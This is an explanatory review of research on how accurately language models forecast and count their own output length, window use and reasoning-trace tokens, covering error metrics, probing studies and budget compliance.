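# How accurately language models estimate their own output length and token counts

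## Tokens, context windows and four kinds of length estimate

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Developers pay by the token, and a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once. People therefore ask models how many tokens an answer will take, how many a document contains, or whether there is room for another file. The model replies with an estimate in ordinary text, which can be badly wrong because generating text does not require counting it. Tests of these estimates differ in the quantity they ask for and in how they score the reply, so two results can seem to contradict each other when they measure different things.

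### Tokens and tokenizers

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. In English a token commonly runs from one character to one word, and the space before a word usually belongs to that word's token, according to OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's open-source tokenizer. Different models use different splits. Here are two that OpenAI gives for the same short string, with ␣ standing for a space:

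| Tokenizer | Tokens in "2 + 2 = 4" | Count |
|---|---|---|
| r50k_base (GPT-3 models) | `2` `␣+` `␣2` `␣=` `␣4` | 5 |
| o200k_base (GPT-4o) | `2` `␣+` `␣` `2` `␣=` `␣` `4` | 7 |

The newer tokenizer produces more tokens here, but for a Japanese birthday greeting of nine characters it produces fewer, 8 against 14, so no single factor converts one count into the other. Counts also differ between recent models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the new tokenizer turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as the Opus 4.6 tokenizer, depending on the content. An estimate that was right for Opus 4.6 could be about a quarter too low for Opus 4.7, so testers have to count with the tokenizer of the model they are testing.

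Chat formatting adds tokens that readers don't see. The sample code in OpenAI's guide counts three extra tokens for each message and three more to start the reply. A set of six short sample messages comes to 129 tokens for GPT-4 and 124 for GPT-4o, and at least 21 tokens in each total are formatting.

### Generation, one token at a time

*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes how a model generates text. The server maps each token of the prompt to an integer. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the sequence and runs the computation again, so a 200-token response takes 200 passes. The loop normally ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token. The position of that token determines the length of the response, and at the start there is no finished draft to measure.

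Because the selection usually involves chance, the same prompt yields responses of different lengths. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation on a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers drew ten completions from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and compared the length of each with the median of the other nine. The average gap was 34.8 tokens. A forecast that uses only the prompt cannot be expected to have a much smaller average error. Agents, language models that work on a task over many calls with tools, also vary from run to run.

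A diffusion language model fills in a whole block of positions over several passes instead of generating tokens in sequence. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one that settles the length of its output almost immediately. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model assigned nearly 100% probability to padding at every position beyond 55 by the end of its first pass, before it had settled on the words.

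### The window, the output limit and the reasoning trace

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, input and output together. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists what counts towards it: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), every message, tool results, images, documents, tool definitions, and whatever the model generates in the current turn. The output limit is the maximum number of tokens a model may generate in one response, and it is usually much smaller than the context window. Claude Fable 5 has a window of one million tokens but can generate at most 128,000 per response. A developer can set a lower limit with Anthropic's `max_tokens` parameter. The API, the interface through which programs call the model, cuts off a response when it reaches that limit.

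A reasoning model generates working text, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. It takes up space in the context window, and OpenAI charges for it as output, although developers cannot read it. In OpenAI's example usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, which leaves 162 for everything else. The questions "How many tokens did you generate?" and "How long is your answer?" therefore have very different correct answers, and a test that doesn't specify which count is wanted will mark some correct estimates as wrong. Since the trace counts toward the output limit, a response can also run out of tokens before any visible text appears. OpenAI advises developers who are starting with these models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

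By default, Anthropic keeps old traces in the context window for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models and strips them for earlier ones. Two conversations that look identical on screen can therefore take up different amounts of the window.

### Four quantities

A *length forecast* is a model's stated estimate, before generation, of how many tokens it will produce or use. An *after-the-fact count* is its stated estimate of the length of a text already in its context. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained such counts in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* by giving each of 1,000 summaries back to the model that wrote it and asking for the summary's length in tokens.

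*Window position* is the number of tokens of the context window already in use, and so also the number left. *Remaining need* is the number of tokens that a model or agent will still use before it finishes its task. For a single response, Merzouk and colleagues write it as *r* = *T* − *t*, where *T* is the total length and *t* is the number of tokens generated so far. Remaining need has little to do with the room left in the window. A model may have 160,000 tokens of room and need only 400 of them. Engineers who predict lengths to schedule work on servers also separate prediction before generation from prediction during it, as *Length Value Model* (2026) notes, because the partial response is new evidence.

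In an invented example, a user asks a reasoning model with a 200,000-token context window to summarise a report. The instructions take 2,000 tokens and the report 30,000. The model generates a reasoning trace of 1,480 tokens and then a summary of 520. Before and after generation, a tester asks the model for the length of the summary. The tester also interrupts the model 100 tokens into the summary to ask for the other two quantities.

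| Quantity | True value | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Length forecast, summary only | 520 | 500 |
| Window position | 33,580 used | 12,000 used |
| Remaining need | 420 | 400 |
| After-the-fact count, summary only | 520 | 300 |

The forecast is nearly right, but the model could have made it without counting, since summaries of reports often run to about that length. It could also have estimated the remaining need by subtraction from the forecast. Neither method helps with window position, which requires the model to estimate the length of a long document it did not write. Its count of the finished summary is off by more than 40%, even though it can inspect the whole text and would have been more accurate repeating the forecast. It is just as possible for a model to count finished text well but forecast poorly, because the text it has to forecast does not exist yet.

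A model can also make its own forecast come true. If the number 500 is in the context while the model writes, the model may write to that length, and the test then measures how well the model controls length as much as how well it predicts it. Xiao and colleagues separate the two by reporting one error for the gap between the length a model estimates and the length of its text, and another for the gap between the text's length and the length the user requested.

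### What a model has to go on

The text so far is a model's most direct evidence for a token count. The context contains every token of the prompt and the output, so in principle it has the information needed for an exact count. It doesn't have the same information about seconds. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), a model estimating how long a task will take it has human task durations from its training data and, if someone supplies it, the current time, but has no information about its own speed or the time elapsed. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another, but the text and its token count would be the same.

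Language models of the usual design also process each token together with a signal of its position in the sequence, which they need in order to use word order properly. This signal is part of the model's internal arithmetic and does not appear in the text as a number the model could copy. Merzouk and colleagues trained probes, which are small predictors, on models' internal activations. The probes predicted remaining length better than a constant guess did in all 20 combinations of model and dataset that the researchers tested, so the activations do contain information about length. Because a probe reads the activations directly, it cannot show whether a model can put that information into words when asked.

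A model can also use patterns from training, such as how long emails, proofs and summaries tend to be and what people have written about the number of tokens in a word. These can support a good guess about a typical case but are less useful for an unusual one, and advice written for an older tokenizer may mislead.

Finally, the context may contain token usage figures, which Anthropic inserts automatically for some Claude models but not others. Xiao and colleagues inserted their own with an external program that interrupts the model at the end of a sentence and writes the number of tokens used so far into the text.

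Without such figures, a model has no token counter it can read. OpenAI reports exact usage to the developer in a field of the response object, which a model can't use while it is still writing. The output limit is also missing from the model's context unless someone states it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* contrasts `max_tokens`, which the API enforces, with an optional advisory budget whose countdown does appear in the model's context. All Things How, a how-to site and a weaker source, explicitly describes `max_tokens` as invisible to the model. A model might therefore correctly forecast that a full answer needs 3,000 tokens and still produce only 1,000 because the developer set that limit.

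When a response is truncated this way, nobody knows how long it would have been, so the tester has no true value to score the estimate against. Merzouk and colleagues therefore excluded every response that reached their cutoff. This is reasonable, but it means their results describe only responses that ended naturally, and the longest responses are the most likely to be missing.

### Measuring the error

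Let *y* be a text's true length and *x* the estimate of it. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, |*x* − *y*|. The mean signed error is the average of *x* − *y*, which is negative when the estimates are too low on average. The ratio of estimate to truth is *x*/*y*, which is above 1 for an overestimate. Rank correlation measures only how well the estimates order the texts by length. It is 1 when the order is correct, near 0 when there is no relation and −1 when the order is exactly reversed.

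These measures can disagree about the same three estimates:

| True length | Estimate | Absolute error | Signed error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | +100 | 2.00 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 600 | 300 | −300 | 0.67 |
| **Mean** | | **133** | **−67** | **1.22** |

The estimates rank the texts perfectly, so the rank correlation is 1, yet they miss by 133 tokens on average. They are 67 tokens too low by the mean signed error but 22% too high by the mean ratio. These measures disagree because the signed error gives most weight to the long text, where the estimate is off by the most tokens, while the mean ratio gives most weight to the short text, where an overestimate of 100 tokens doubles the ratio. The median ratio is exactly 1, which suggests no bias, and the sum of the estimates divided by the sum of the true lengths is 0.86.

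A report that a model "overestimates" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the measure and the range of lengths. The estimates in the table cluster toward the middle, too high for short texts and too low for long ones. Garikaparthi found the same pattern in time forecasts by OLMo3-7B, a small open model. Its forecasts were 1.15 times the true duration for trivial tasks and 1.79 times for easy ones, but 0.69 times for hard tasks and 0.39 times for very hard ones. The median over all tasks was 0.55, and a reader given only that figure could not tell that the model overestimated some tasks.

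A model whose forecasts have a better median ratio can also have a weaker correlation with the true durations. In the same experiment, Qwen3-8B's median forecast was 0.78 times the true duration and GPT-5's was 6.11 times, but the correlation was 0.18 for Qwen3-8B, which was not statistically significant, and 0.55 for GPT-5. A user could make GPT-5's forecasts modestly useful by dividing them by six, but no similar correction would work for Qwen3-8B's because they hardly vary with the true duration.

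Some tests ask for a range instead of a single number. Interval coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the model's range. If the three estimates above had come with a margin of 150 tokens either way, the ranges would have contained the true values of 100 and 400 but missed 900, so coverage would have been two in three. If a model claims 90% confidence, its coverage over many cases should be close to 90%. Because a range from zero to a million tokens contains nearly every answer, wide ranges can easily inflate coverage, so the width of the ranges must be reported too.

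### Comparing with a simple guess

An error of 133 tokens may be good or bad, depending on how much the lengths vary. The natural baseline is to guess the same length every time, and the median is the constant guess that minimizes mean absolute error. Guessing the median of 400 for each of the three texts above gives an average error of 267, twice the model's. If the true lengths had been 380, 400 and 420 and the model had missed each by 50, its error would be well below 133, but guessing 400 every time would have missed by only 13 on average.

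Merzouk and colleagues make this comparison for their probes. On school mathematics problems, guessing the median missed the length of Llama-3.1-8B's responses by 58.7 tokens on average, while a probe that read the model's state at the end of the prompt missed by 42.3. The run-to-run spread was 34.8 tokens, which left little room for improvement. A simple statistical formula that used only the prompt's length and wording missed by 50.5, achieving about half of the probe's improvement over the median. Their median is a strict standard because they computed it from the same responses they used to score the probe. A user would have to take the typical length from earlier responses, which would usually do slightly worse.

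An estimate that a model states in words should also be compared with a simple guess. When the model predicts a response's length before writing it, that guess is the usual length of responses to that kind of request. For a finished text, it can be the number of characters multiplied by a fixed factor.

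## Forecasting the length of an answer before writing it

Researchers began to study length forecasts because responses of unpredictable length waste computing time. A server usually runs several requests together in a batch. In the simplest arrangement, a short response waits for the longest one in its batch while the hardware keeps computing tokens that nobody needs. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling*, found that these tokens made up 66% of all tokens generated in their batches. Unknown lengths also waste memory. *S³* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that one serving framework of the time reserved enough memory for the longest possible response to every request, which left room for fewer requests in a batch. A server that knew the lengths in advance could group requests with responses of similar length. Zheng and colleagues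 proposed asking the model to predict those lengths.

### Asking for the number first

The researchers added an instruction to each request telling the model to estimate how many words its response would contain, print that number on the first line, and answer on a new line. For the request "Create a fun math question for children", GPT-4 estimated 60 words and Claude estimated 225. ChatGPT estimated 4 words and then wrote a 17-word question. Vicuna, a small open chatbot derived from Meta's LLaMA, printed 101 and stopped without writing a question. The researchers asked for words because they found models' estimates more reliable in words than in tokens, though they give no figures for the difference.

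The forecasts for 175 instructions were scored in two ways. The same-response error compares a forecast with the length of the answer that follows it. The separate-run error compares the forecast with the length of a separate response to the original request, which did not mention forecasting.

| Model | Same-response error (words) | Separate-run error (words) | Within 100 words, same response | Within 100 words, separate run |
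|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 | 100 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude | 37 | 63 | 96% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 51 | 89 | 90% | 68% |
| Bard | 70 | 130 | 72% | 50% |
| HuggingChat-30B | 77 | 113 | 72% | 72% |
| Vicuna-13B | 94 | 92 | 73% | 75% |
| Vicuna-7B | 123 | 122 | 65% | 65% |

GPT-4 was the most accurate forecaster in the same-response test, missing by 22 words on average and always by less than 100. In separate runs its error was 100 words, and it ranked fourth, behind Claude, ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models with more parameters forecast better. The same-response errors fit that conclusion, but in separate runs the 30-billion-parameter HuggingChat did worse than Vicuna-13B, which has fewer than half as many parameters.

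### When the forecast shapes the answer

If a model forecasts 100 words for every request and then writes exactly 100 words, its forecast matches that response with zero error, but it hasn't predicted how long its answer would have been without the forecast.

Comparing the two errors shows how far a model writes to fit its own forecast. An ordinary language model prints the number before making any of the random choices that determine the rest of the answer. If the number had no effect on the answer, the answer's length would be as hard to predict as that of a fresh run, and the two errors would be about equal. Vicuna's errors fit this pattern almost exactly. GPT-4's separate-run error is more than four times its same-response error, which suggests that most of its apparent accuracy came from writing to fit the number. Zheng and colleagues also interpret their results this way, saying that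 the estimates had almost no effect on the small models' answers, while GPT-4 and Claude tended to tailor their answers to their estimates.

A tester could measure this effect directly by replacing the model's forecast with a random number and checking whether the answer's length follows it. If the length moves most of the way towards the random number, the same-response error is a poor measure of how well the model predicts.

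A forecast can still be useful to a user if the model then writes an answer that roughly matches it. GPT-4's answers in this test always came within 100 words of its forecast, so someone who needs to know how much text is coming can rely on its number there. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a server could use such forecasts to schedule requests to GPT-4 or Claude without any further training. The drawback is that users may get answers of a different length from the ones they would have received without a forecast, and the forecast doesn't show that the model could have predicted the length of those original answers.

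Getting the forecast and the answer in separate runs prevents the forecast from influencing the answer, but variation in length between runs then limits how low any forecaster's error can be and how high its correlation can be. Suppose the average length for different requests varies with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and responses to the same request vary around their average with a standard deviation of 50. A forecaster that knew the exact average for every request would still have a correlation of only 100/√(100² + 50²), or 0.89, with the length of a single response. If the standard deviation for responses to the same request were 100 tokens instead, the maximum correlation would be 0.71.

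When the forecast and the response come from separate runs, the error therefore needs to be compared with two figures, the spread in length across repeated responses and the error from guessing the same length every time. Zheng and colleagues show that three responses to the same instruction often differ widely in length, but they don't give either figure for their 175 test instructions, so GPT-4's error of 100 words could be close to the best possible result or no better than a constant guess.

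Another weakness of the separate-run test is that it uses two different prompts. GPT-4 makes its forecast in reply to a prompt that asks for a number and then an answer, but the researchers score the forecast against an answer to the plain request. If the extra instruction makes GPT-4 write more briefly, a forecast that is accurate for the answer it was about to write can be too low for the one the researchers measured. In a cleaner test, researchers would ask GPT-4 only for the length of its answer to the plain request and compare the forecast with several answers to that request.

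### Training a model to forecast

Zheng and colleagues used a prompt that asked for only a number when they trained Vicuna-7B to forecast its own response lengths in tokens. They had the model answer each of 10,000 instructions four times and took the length of the longest response, rounded up to the next multiple of 50, as the correct forecast. The model then learned to reply to the prompt with that number. They chose the longest response because forecasts that are too low are worse for a server than forecasts that are too high. Their server stopped any response that exceeded the forecasts for its batch and had to generate it again later.

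On 10,000 other instructions like those in the training set, training cut the average error from 193 tokens to 63 and raised the share of forecasts within 100 tokens from 59% to 81%. Some of this improvement probably came from learning that the target was the length of the longest of several responses, which an untrained model would have no reason to forecast. On 429 prompts from a different collection, where the responses were longer and more varied, the trained model's error was 139 tokens, more than twice as large as on the first set, and the untrained model's was 358.

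The paper does not report the error of a constant guess for this experiment either, but another of its results suggests what it would have been. The researchers also trained small neural networks to predict the length of Vicuna's answers from the activations of two other models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. Both networks had an error of 127 tokens, with 35% of their predictions within 50 tokens and 53% within 100. Identical results from such different models suggest that both networks predicted the same length for every answer. If so, Vicuna's untrained forecasts were much worse than a constant guess, and its trained forecasts had half the error of a constant guess.

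More accurate forecasts let the server produce more responses per second. Grouping requests by the untrained model's forecasts raised the rate by 15%, and using the trained model's forecasts raised it by 86%. Perfect knowledge of the lengths would have raised it by 107%. Training the model on the mean of the four lengths instead of the maximum reduced the gain from 86% to 45%, because the share of responses that the server had to generate again rose from 15.3% to 29.8%.

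### Untrained forecasts from newer open models

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, ran a separate-run test on later models and asked them to estimate the length of their answers in tokens instead of words. They tested four models trained to follow instructions (Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat), along with the base model behind each one, which lacks that training. They told the instruction-trained models to put the estimate between two markers and then answer. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them a few worked examples with the lengths filled in. The questions came from UltraChat, a large collection of chat conversations.

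The researchers measured the true length from an answer they had collected in an earlier run with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same response every time. This removes the random variation that limits forecast accuracy in Zheng and colleagues' test. The prompts still differed, because the forecasting prompt included an instruction that the prompt for the scored answer did not.

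Dong and colleagues measured the rank correlation between forecast and actual lengths. They describe it as near zero for base models, even with the worked examples, and only marginally better for most of the instruction-trained models. The forecasts therefore barely distinguished questions that would get long answers from those that would get short ones. Misjudging the number of tokens per word cannot explain this, because a model that always halved the true length would still have a rank correlation of 1.

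The researchers trained probes to predict the length of each answer from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had generated anything. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true lengths on instruction-trained models and more weakly on base models. When the researchers trained a probe on one collection of prompts and tested it on another, its predictions were less accurate but still correlated strongly with the true lengths. Within a family of models, probes did better on the larger versions. The prompt, or the way the models process it, therefore provided good information about the length of the answer, but the models' stated forecasts reflected little of this information.

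### What linear probes recover

The probes in Dong and colleagues' experiment were small neural networks, which can do some computing of their own. Merzouk and colleagues used linear probes, which multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. A linear probe can therefore only recover information that the model has already put into a simple form. Merzouk and colleagues trained one probe on the last position of the prompt to predict the total length of the response, then divided its error by the error from always guessing the dataset's median length. A ratio below 1 means the probe did better than the guess.

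| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice with reasoning) | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| OpenThoughts-1k (long reasoning problems) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 0.76 | 0.69 | not run |

The probe had 12% to 43% lower error than the median guess in every case, but its forecasts were still rough. In its best case, Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, it was off by 117 tokens on average, compared with 204 for the median guess. Part of the remaining error comes from run-to-run variation. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, the probe closed 69% of the gap between the median guess's error and the spread of repeated responses.

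The researchers trained a second probe to predict, at every position in the response, how many tokens remained. To test whether the activations gain new information as the model writes, they compared this probe with a countdown that starts from the forecast at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token. On school mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, the median guess missed the remaining length by 70.2 tokens, the countdown by 44.0 and the second probe by 36.6. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the second probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, was level with it in two and did worse in five. In most cases, then, the activations partway through a response contain information about its length that the initial forecast did not.

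As a check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on shuffled lengths, which left no real pattern to learn. Its error was about 67 tokens, close to the error from guessing the median, compared with 34.5 tokens for the probe trained on the true lengths.

If a model estimates its remaining length rather than just counting down, the estimate should rise when the response turns out to need more work. Merzouk and colleagues looked for such a rise at the word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model retracts a step and starts again. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, because the stronger models rarely make mistakes on school mathematics and Llama-3.1-8B never wrote "Wait". The word appeared 55 times in 1,287 responses. At those points, the predicted remaining length rose in 95% of cases, and the average change was an increase of 72.8 tokens. At comparable positions in other responses,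 it fell by 0.7 tokens on average.

This result fits a model that revises its estimate after an error, but it has a simpler explanation. Text that follows "Wait" tends to be long, so the probe may have learned to add tokens whenever that word appears, whether or not the model represents that more work is coming. The researchers matched their comparison positions by how far into the response they were and by the probe's accuracy on that response, but not by the word itself, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations. All 55 cases also came from the half of the responses where the probe was least accurate. In the example they show in detail, the prediction correctly rose, from 71 tokens to 277, but remained far below the true figure of 802.

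### Other ways to read the length

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, built a length predictor for servers. It uses the activations at every position of the prompt instead of only the last. It averages them, giving more weight to positions where the model's next-token probabilities have high entropy, meaning the model is more uncertain about what comes next. A small trained component turns this average into probabilities for 20 ranges of length, and then into a single expected length.

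With Qwen2.5-7B, the predictor's error averaged 103.5 tokens across three kinds of task, compared with 126.6 when the researchers used only the last position of the prompt. The difference was largest for questions about long documents (81.6 tokens against 135.4) and small for reasoning tasks. Probing only the last position of a long prompt may therefore underestimate how much information about length the activations contain.

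The paper also lists forecasts that a language model states in words, and their error is nearly three times as large, at 301.7 tokens. This isn't a clean comparison of activations and stated forecasts, because it is unclear whether each tested model was forecasting its own answers. Xie and colleagues describe the stated-forecast method as a Vicuna model that they prompted or trained to predict its own lengths, but their table lists it as a predictor for Qwen, Llama, GPT-4 and Claude 2.

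*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* estimates the length of a text-diffusion model's answer from the model's ordinary output, without training a probe. After each pass, the model assigns every position a probability *p* of being padding, which marks the unused space after the end of the text. The expected length is the sum of 1 − *p* over all positions. For example, if four positions have padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the expected length is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0, or 2.5 tokens. In the photosynthesis example, the model assigned padding to everything beyond position 55 after one pass, and the finished answer had 50 tokens. When the researchers varied the number of sentences they asked for, the expected length after one pass closely tracked the final length, and after two more passes it predicted the final length almost perfectly.

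The experiment used a single question, and the prompt stated the number of sentences, which is a strong clue to the length. DiffusionGemma also carries its predictions from one pass to the next, so an early guess about where the text ends can influence where it does end. Like GPT-4's same-response forecasts, the early estimate may be accurate because the model then writes to fit it.

### Does the model know what a probe can read?

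Dong and colleagues interpret the gap between probes and stated forecasts as a sign that models have limited self-awareness and encode more about their coming answers than they can explicitly access. There is good evidence that the models encode this information, but the claim that they cannot fully access it depends on a comparison that favours the probe. The researchers trained each probe on the true lengths of 60% of the responses and searched for the layer and probe size that worked best. The instruction-trained models got one sentence of instructions and were never told how long any of their answers had been. They could do badly because they cannot access the information or because they have had no practice in turning it into a number.

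Zheng and colleagues trained both a probe and the model itself to predict answer length. The probe, a small neural network trained on Vicuna-7B's activations, had an error of 73 tokens. When Vicuna stated the length itself, its error was 193 tokens before training and 63 after, so most of the gap between the two methods in that experiment came from a lack of training. A stated forecast can therefore match a probe once the model has learned from examples, at least for one small model and one kind of instruction.

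The training changed Vicuna's weights, so it may have taught the model a new way to guess the length from the wording of the request, rather than just how to report lengths it already knew. Any competent reader could predict that a request for a list of 20 ideas will get a longer answer than a request for a capital city. Merzouk and colleagues' simple formula, which used only the prompt, achieved about half of their probe's improvement. Xie and colleagues report that a small separate model, trained to sort prompts into ten ranges of length, predicted the lengths of GPT-4's responses without access to GPT-4's activations. Its error was 96 tokens, not much worse than the 87 of their own method.

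If a model has special knowledge of its own answers, its activations should predict their length better than another model's activations do. The evidence on this is mixed. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a network given Vicuna's activations predicted the length of Vicuna's answers with an error of 73 tokens, while networks given GPT-2's or LLaMA-7B's activations had errors of 127. But when the researchers instead fine-tuned each model to predict the length through a special token, LLaMA-7B had an error of 81 tokens on Vicuna's answers, slightly lower than Vicuna's own error of 84. Vicuna therefore had no advantage in predicting its own answers by this method, though it is a fine-tuned LLaMA, so the two models probably process many prompts alike.

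A probe also adds information about the kind of text it will be used on. Merzouk and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, comparing them with a baseline that always guessed the new dataset's median length. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the baseline in 29 of 44 cases, but those trained on synthetic counting tasks beat it in only 2 of 28. With Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on long reasoning problems missed the remaining length of school mathematics answers by an average of 107.9 tokens, compared with 70.2 for the baseline. The activations may well contain a general signal of length, but a probe needs the right conversion into tokens for each kind of text. A model asked to estimate length without being trained for the task has to find that conversion on its own.

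To test whether the model uses this information about length when it writes, Merzouk and colleagues added the direction their probe had learned to Llama-3.1-8B's activations during generation. At a layer in the upper part of the network, shifting the activations one way along this direction shortened the average answer from 227 tokens to 155, and shifting them the other way lengthened it to 283. At two earlier layers the effect was erratic, and stronger shifts often produced responses that ran to the cutoff or text to which the unmodified model would have assigned very low probability. The experiment shows that intervening on this direction can control length, but not that the model uses it in normal operation. The researchers also did not test whether a random direction would have had a similar effect. For these reasons, they avoid saying that the model plans its length.

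The evidence suggests that the activations of small open models contain information about the length of the coming answer, although a reader could infer some of it from the prompt alone. Without further training, these models hardly use this information when asked to estimate that length.

### Frontier models

None of these studies tested a 2026 frontier model's forecasts of the length of an ordinary answer. Zheng and colleagues tested chatbots from 2023, and Dong and colleagues asked models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to state forecasts. Merzouk and colleagues ran a single check on a 32-billion-parameter model, where the prompt-end probe's ratio to the median guess was 0.71, and left frontier models to future work. They did not ask any model to state a forecast.

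Newer models could do better because their training data may include more discussion of tokens and response lengths. A reasoning model can also draft the answer in its reasoning trace and estimate the draft's length before it states a number, which the models in these tests could not do. Its forecast would then be partly a count of finished text, and the hard part would be predicting the length of the trace itself.

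Outsiders can't train probes on a closed model because they can't see its activations, but they can still test the length forecasts it states. They would ask the model only for its predicted length, then collect about ten answers to the same request, without the forecasting question, in separate runs. They would then compare the forecast's error with the spread of the answers' lengths and with the error of a constant guess based on earlier answers.

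## Forecasting the length of a reasoning trace

A reasoning model's visible answer is often a small part of what it generates. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows a usage record in which OpenAI's o4-mini generated 2,624 reasoning tokens and a 326-token answer to a short mathematics problem. Predicting the cost or waiting time therefore mostly requires forecasting the length of the reasoning trace.

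### Why a trace is harder to forecast than an answer

The wording of a request often gives some idea of how long the answer will be, but the length of a reasoning trace also depends on wrong turns and checks that have not happened yet. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) studied the traces of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and found that R1 typically defines the problem, works towards an interim solution and then re-examines that solution several times. The paper attributes the length of the traces to these frequent re-examinations, many of which repeat earlier reasoning.

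*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from a small model trained on R1's output. The problem is to find the number of fish, given the number of snails in two aquariums. The model reaches the correct answer, 7, after a few lines of algebra and confirms it. It then questions the wording, sets up the same equation again and repeats the check several times before giving 7 as its final answer. A length forecast based only on the algebra the problem needed would have been far too low.

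*Fuel Gauge*, a 2026 paper on predicting trace length, treats the end of reasoning as a random event that can occur at each token. In a simple version of this model, if the probability of stopping were 1/5,000 at every token, the average trace would have 5,000 tokens, but half of all traces would end within about 3,470 tokens and one in ten would run past 11,500. Even a forecaster who knew the probability exactly would miss by about 3,470 tokens on average. Real traces should be more predictable, because a model is more likely to stop after confirming an answer than in the middle of a calculation.

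The average length over many problems is much easier to predict than the length of a single response. The small model in the snail example averaged 2,865 tokens on school mathematics, 5,327 on harder competition problems and 14,444 on AIME 2025, a difficult US high-school competition. Anyone who can judge the difficulty of a problem could rank those sets by average length. For single responses to long reasoning problems, Merzouk and colleagues' probes did only modestly better than guessing the median.

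Developers can also change how long a model reasons. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lengthened its answers on AIME 2026 from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. A forecast that doesn't account for the setting could be wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

### Forecasting, compliance and choosing a budget

A model's ability to forecast how long it will reason is easy to confuse with its ability to keep its reasoning to a requested length (compliance) or to choose a sensible token budget for a problem. In a hypothetical example, a user asks a model to reason for 2,000 tokens. The model predicts that it will use 8,000 and uses 8,100, although 3,000 would have been enough for a correct answer. When asked to recommend a budget, it suggests 1,000. Its forecast is accurate, but it exceeds the requested length and misjudges the budget.

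| Ability | What the tester compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Forecast and actual length | 8,000 and 8,100 |
| Compliance | Requested and actual length | 2,000 and 8,100 |
| Choosing a budget | Recommended budget and smallest sufficient length | 1,000 and 3,000 |

This model forecasts very well, although it used four times the requested length and recommended a third of what the problem needed. A model that misses a requested length may therefore still be able to forecast its own length. A model that always reasons for about 8,000 tokens has the easiest forecast to make, since it can give the same number every time. Conversely, training may teach a model to stop near any requested length without teaching it to predict how long it would reason if no length were requested.

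A sensible budget can also be shorter than the model's usual trace. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 was most accurate within a certain range of lengths for each problem, and substantially less accurate beyond it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) limited the reasoning of open models on questions about what people believe and intend. When a trace reached the limit, the researchers ended it and had the model answer. On one benchmark, the best limit they tried was 1,000 tokens for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,000 for a 32-billion-parameter one. On another, the larger model did best with 1,000. A good budget depends on both the model and the problem, so an accurate forecast of the usual length isn't enough to set one.

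### Asking for a particular length

Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 problems from AIME 2024 and stated in the prompt a token budget for its reasoning. R1 used about 8,000 tokens regardless of the budget. They conclude that R1 cannot control the length of its reasoning.

This could mean that R1 misjudges its length or that it doesn't use the request. A model that aimed for the requested length but misjudged its own would still write more when asked for more. R1's traces stayed nearly the same length, which suggests that the request had little influence on when it stopped. Its training may explain this, since the published account describes rewards for correct answers, format and consistent language but none for keeping to a length. The problems may also have needed more tokens than the smaller budgets allowed. Nobody asked R1 to predict its length, so the result would have been the same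 even if it could have accurately predicted 8,000 tokens.

In a similar test, Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, school mathematics problems from GSM8K and stated a thinking budget in the prompt. The model used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024. The request did have an effect here, but quadrupling the budget raised use by only 70%. The model went 69% over the smaller budget and stayed 28% under the larger one, which counts as compliance if the budget is a maximum rather than a target.

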